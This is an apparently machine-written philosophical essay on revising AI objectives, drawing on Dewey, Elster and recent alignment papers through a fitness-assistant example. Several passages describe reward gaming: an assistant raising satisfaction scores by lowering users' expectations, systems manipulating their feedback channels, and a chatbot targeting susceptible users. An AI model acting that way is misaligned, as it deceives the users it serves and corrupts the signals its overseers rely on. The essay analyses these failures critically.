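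Dewey agreed that judging involves comparison. In the chapter "Educational Values" of *Democracy and Education* (Owl Eyes), he wrote that people have to estimate the things they judge against "some further end". But he thought people need to compare things only when they must give up one to get another. Someone who enjoys a talk with friends at one time and a symphony at another has no reason to rank them. A standard can therefore arise with a particular choice, without a complete ranking beforehand.

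A standard may not always be a target. A doctor's yearly examination can provide evidence against the fitness formula without being a target, as long as the developer does not use it to choose between versions of the assistant. In a bi-level system, by contrast, the measure the outer loop optimises is a target from the start.

The argument breaks down at its last step. Write $J(s,r)$ for "standard $s$ justifies revision $r$". The earlier steps support the formula on the left, but a single final objective requires the one on the right:

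$$\forall r\,\exists s\; J(s,r)\qquad\qquad \exists s\,\forall r\; J(s,r)$$

Even if every revision has some standard that justifies it, it doesn't follow that one standard justifies every revision. The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the same logical point about a different argument in a 1948 radio debate, when he said that every human being has a mother but that this doesn't mean the human race has one.

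Checking one measure against another need not lead to an endless chain of standards, because measures can correct one another in turn. Suppose the developer of a fitness app lowers the weight on step count in March because the user feels worn out. In June a blood test traces the tiredness to low iron, so the developer stops treating tiredness as a sign of too much exercise. By September the blood tests are normal but the user still gets out of breath on the stairs, so the developer stops treating good blood tests as enough to show that the user is well. Each measure has corrected another, and none is the final standard for the rest. This works only if the measures can fail independently, and not if they all come from one loose wristband and can be wrong together.

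The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea, without ever taking it into dock. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. The sailors do have a fixed objective, which is to stay afloat, and the fitness user has something similar in staying alive. But staying afloat only rules out bad repairs. It doesn't determine what the ship should look like or where it should go.

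### Ends that change with their means

In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey set out the *end-in-view* as his alternative to fixed final ends. An end-in-view is an aim that someone adopts to resolve a particular difficulty, and it is incomplete until the person knows how to reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker heading for a lake who comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and the walker has poor balance, so the lake becomes less attractive. A hungry-looking bear on the far side makes it less attractive still, and the walker decides not to go.

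In this example, the value of the end depends on what must be given up to reach it and on the consequences of reaching it. Dewey therefore thought it irrational to fix an end before examining both.

Dewey's example of a man buying a suit applies to formulas with weights. The man usually cares more about durability and low cost than about style. But this suit is for job interviews, so he may decide that style matters more than usual because he has to impress the interviewers, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only a few times. His old weights came from choices unlike this one. Dewey argued that people cannot tell how much weight a quality deserves until they see it combined with others in the options before them.

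Critics object that the walker must already have feared injury and the man must already have wanted a job. Dewey accepted this, agreeing that deliberation always relies on something the person values and does not question at the time. He denied only that any such value is permanently beyond question, since the person may examine it later.

That leaves open which changes of end are reasonable. In the 1990s the philosopher Henry Richardson gave a fuller account, centred on *specification*. People can reason about final ends, which they pursue for their own sake, by making them more specific. "Being healthy" might become "being able to carry my grandchildren upstairs when I am seventy". The more specific end fills in what health is for this person, rather than being a means to it.

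Specification can also remove a conflict without putting both sides on one scale. The user torn between the marathon and the Sunday lunches might decide that they run to test themselves, and that a Saturday race would do that. Richardson judges a specification by how well it fits the person's other commitments and considered judgements. But several incompatible specifications may fit equally well.

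### From a lower heart rate to less anxiety

Suppose a user asks the fitness assistant for help lowering their resting heart rate, and the developer rewards the assistant only for that. In week eight the user complains, and the developer changes the objective to reducing anxiety.

| | Resting heart rate | Pulse checks a day | Anxious evenings a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 74 | 10 | 4 |
| Week 8, after training for a lower heart rate | 66 | 35 | 6 |
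| Week 16, after training for less anxiety | 68 | 5 | 2 |

The assistant had succeeded by its own formula in week eight, but the user felt worse. When the developer asked why the heart rate mattered, the user said a pounding heart at night had been frightening and a lower rate had seemed to be the cure. The developer hid the live pulse display, swapped some hard sessions for evening walks, and began scoring the assistant on the user's reports of anxious evenings.

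The old formula ranks week eight above week sixteen and the new one does the reverse, so neither can show that the revision was an improvement, but other facts can. The user wanted a lower heart rate to get relief from fear. The old goal failed to bring that relief, and the new one helps explain why, because constant measurement fed the worry. The user would have chosen the new goal at the start if they had known what week eight would be like. The revision could also have failed, since the developer would have had good reason to withdraw it if the user had still reported six anxious evenings a week.

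A higher score alone would not justify changing the objective. If the developer had switched to rewarding steps because the user's step count was already rising, the score would have gone up, but the complaint would have remained.

In this revision, the developer largely discovered an objective the user already had, because the user had always wanted a lower heart rate as a means to less anxiety. But suppose that by week twenty the user has noticed that anxious evenings are rarest when they turn down every invitation. Less anxiety could now mean having as few anxious evenings as possible, or being able to go to a party without dreading it for days. Nothing the user wanted in week one determines which. The user chooses the second, but another user with the same history might reasonably choose the first.

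One can still describe the user's choice as the discovery of a hidden fixed objective, but only after the user has chosen. This description would fit any outcome, so it cannot predict which one will occur. A utility function that assigns 1 to whatever a policy does has the same problem.

### What "works" takes for granted

William James, another founder of pragmatism, said that an idea is true to the extent that it works. Bertrand Russell objected that before we can call a belief true because its effects are good, we must know what is good and what effects the belief has. He made a similar complaint about Dewey. If someone asks whether you had coffee this morning, you normally try to remember. A follower of Dewey, he joked, would have to compare the consequences of believing it with those of not believing it and decide which were more satisfactory.

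Russell also said that James was committed to the truth of "Santa Claus exists", since the belief makes children happy. Papyshev (2025), in *Reversing the logic of generative AI alignment*, repeats a standard reply that James could call the belief "good for so much", but would call it wholly true only if it did not clash with other vital benefits.

The developer should side with Russell about facts. Whether the user had two anxious evenings or six cannot depend on which answer is more convenient. Otherwise, any formula could be made to work by misreading the data. His objection also shows that "it works" is never a complete reason for choosing an end, because someone must already value the result. Dewey replies that this earlier valuation may be provisional, and Russell's argument does not show that it must be the same every time.

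"What works" also leaves open the harder question of whom it works for. An employer who pays for the assistant may want fewer sick days, while the user wants quiet evenings. The philosopher Richard Rorty, in a passage on Dewey reproduced in *Delirium Quantum* (2009), says that justification always comes from the point of view of "the survivors, the victors".

Taken literally, "what works" would let a developer improve the results by driving people away. Suppose 1,000 people use the assistant, 600 rate it 8 out of 10, and 400 rate it 3, for an average of 6. If the 400 stop using it, the average rises to 8 although nobody is better off. Dewey's test was wider, because he asked people to revise their judgements in light of the consequences for everyone. That avoids the problem, but only by adding a moral commitment that everyone counts, which "what works" does not include.

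### Ends that shrink to fit

For Dewey, nobody can determine an end-in-view apart from the means actually available (Sudarminta, 2014). This leaves room for self-deception. In the fable, the fox who cannot reach the grapes decides that they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for cases like this, in which people come to want less because they can get less, usually without noticing.

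Suppose the assistant fails to reduce the user's anxious evenings, and after some months the user says a few bad evenings are part of life. The developer makes "accepting bad evenings" the new goal, and the assistant meets it at once. The revision resolves the complaint and fits the user's other commitments, so it could pass both Dewey's and Richardson's tests.

People who give up a goal they can't reach are not always rationalising. A runner with a ruined knee may take up swimming and come to love it. Elster suggested that preferences learned from experience tend to last when people gain more options, while preferences that reflect a lack of options tend to reverse. The developer could test this by offering the user a month of a therapy that has helped similar people. If the user takes the offer and stops talking about acceptance, the new goal was probably resignation. The switch from heart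 rate to anxiety seems less likely to be a rationalisation, because the user's heart rate was already falling and keeping the old goal would have been easier.

Optimisation makes the problem worse. If satisfaction is results minus expectations, a user who hoped for four fewer anxious evenings and got two has a score of −2. Had the user hoped for only one, the same result would score +1. An assistant rewarded for satisfaction can therefore gain 3 points by lowering the user's expectations, without helping at all. This is a reason not to let the assistant propose easier goals on its own, and to have someone else periodically revisit the abandoned ones.

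### Who revises the standards of an AI system

Some writers on AI want to replace fixed objectives with standards that people keep revising, partly because the usual training methods rely on preferences recorded at one time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that when developers train on preferences, the released model keeps following the ones they collected even as users and the world change.

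Papyshev proposes that developers study cases in which AI systems have done damage and derive their principles from those. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has collected more than 15,000 such cases. For example, the developers of a system that removes harmful speech would look at the abuse it missed and the harmless posts it deleted, adjust it, and repeat this as new cases came in. Papyshev compares reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, by contrast, to legal formalism, the view that judges deduce verdicts from settled principles.

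Developers would draw up the principles, but Papyshev wants the public to take part. He complains that Anthropic's attempt at public drafting involved only about 1,000 Americans. His proposal includes no procedure for settling disputes among the participants. He also exaggerates how rigid constitutional AI is when he says a system cannot violate its principles. A model trained on the principles may still break them, and Anthropic can rewrite them.

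*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) offers an answer to proposals of this kind by distinguishing what people in fact value, which researchers can observe, from what is worth valuing, which observation alone cannot establish. Papyshev's own example supports the point, since nobody could count a deleted post as a harm without already believing that people should be free to publish such posts. Incidents can therefore correct a norm or make it more precise, but they cannot be its only source. Learning from incidents also comes too late for a failure that leaves nobody able to make corrections, which is the kind Byrnes fears.

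People may also disagree about what counts as harm. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, in which a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it, from *normative indeterminacy*, in which there is no settled standard to learn. Assistance games treat the problem as uncertainty. The paper borrows Ruth Chang's idea that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable in importance but neither better nor equal. Chang was writing about one person's choices, and the paper applies her idea to groups with different interests and unequal power.

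The paper proposes replacing a fixed objective with an agreement about whom the system serves, what it is for and how people will evaluate it. Developers would reopen this agreement when they choose the system's inputs, when they optimise it and when they put it into use. Those affected would help to decide, and developers would have to maintain channels for dissent. People should be able to leave the system without penalty, which the paper calls *exit*, or make proposals that get a hearing, which it calls *voice*. If no consensus emerges, developers should keep open the option of not building the system.

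Philosophers such as William MacAskill hold the opposing view, that someone unsure which moral theory is right can still weigh the theories and work out which option is most worth choosing. On that view, disagreement is one more kind of uncertainty. Dobbe and colleagues object that learning people's preferences is inadequate where their behaviour is hard to observe or where observing it would amount to surveillance. This is a good reason to ask people instead of watching them, but it does not show that no right answer exists. Their fallback is to decline to build a system, but that leaves existing arrangements in place, which favours those who already benefit from them.

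In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would agree on one ethics if they had enough time and information. Their title comes from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a quilt rather than to seeing something true more clearly. They think an AI system should behave *appropriately*, which means following the norms of its setting. For example, a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant that helps comedians but not from one that answers technical support questions.

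Systems would keep learning these norms from approval and disapproval. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would each decide some matters, with overlapping authority. An earlier work, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), adds a mechanism for revision. Communities can try out arrangements whose failure would not endanger everyone else, and others can choose to adopt the ones that succeed.

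*Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) takes the opposite position. It argues that the values AI systems align with must ultimately rest on core values that belong to human nature, and it proposes five. Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* instead bases values on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. Leibo and colleagues reject such foundations but deny that this makes them relativists. They say that norms differ between communities, but that researchers can rigorously study which institutions and habits let people with different norms live together.

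This reply still assumes that people should avoid destructive conflict. It also brings back the question of whom an arrangement works for. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that a society can be stable because of coercion or habit, or because powerful people benefit from rules that others resent. If stability were the only standard, such a society would count as a success.

They also consider AI systems that manipulate the feedback they learn from, and recommend many independent feedback channels that become stronger under attack. This design goal may be hard to reach, because a system could learn to exploit the weakest channel, much as the chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues singled out susceptible users.

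Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences, even stable ones, cannot be the target. This is partly because of the problem Elster raised, that people's preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings without becoming better informed. Preferences are still useful as evidence. When raters compare two chatbot answers, they usually judge whether an answer is good of its kind, such as helpful or truthful, and not what would be best for their own lives.

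The target would instead be a set of standards suited to each system's role. A good general assistant would remain unsure what a person values, admit when neither of two options is better, let the person's values develop without steering them, and refuse to harm others. If the user were torn between the marathon and the lunches, it would explain what each choice involves and let them decide.

Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate these standards, and the majority would not always win. If most users wanted a chatbot to write stories that reproduce copyrighted work, copyright holders might still have a veto. Developers might also give more weight to the people most exposed to a harm, who tend to know more about it.

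One objection is that the parties may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that developers can use norms that people *would* agree to, and that each group can run its own system where it hardly affects outsiders. For dangerous systems, they hope negotiation will produce at least minimal safety standards. They add that people are more likely to agree on rules than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

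A weakness of hypothetical agreement is that whoever works out what people would accept gains much of the power that negotiation was supposed to share. Ordinary feedback also does not revise the requirement that standards be justifiable to everyone they affect, and to that extent the sceptics are right that something stays fixed. But the requirement only rules out unfair standards and does not score the rest, so a system cannot maximise it. It could rule out a fitness formula that saves an employer money but deprives its workers of sleep, but it would not determine whether a worker should spend the evening at a party or at home.
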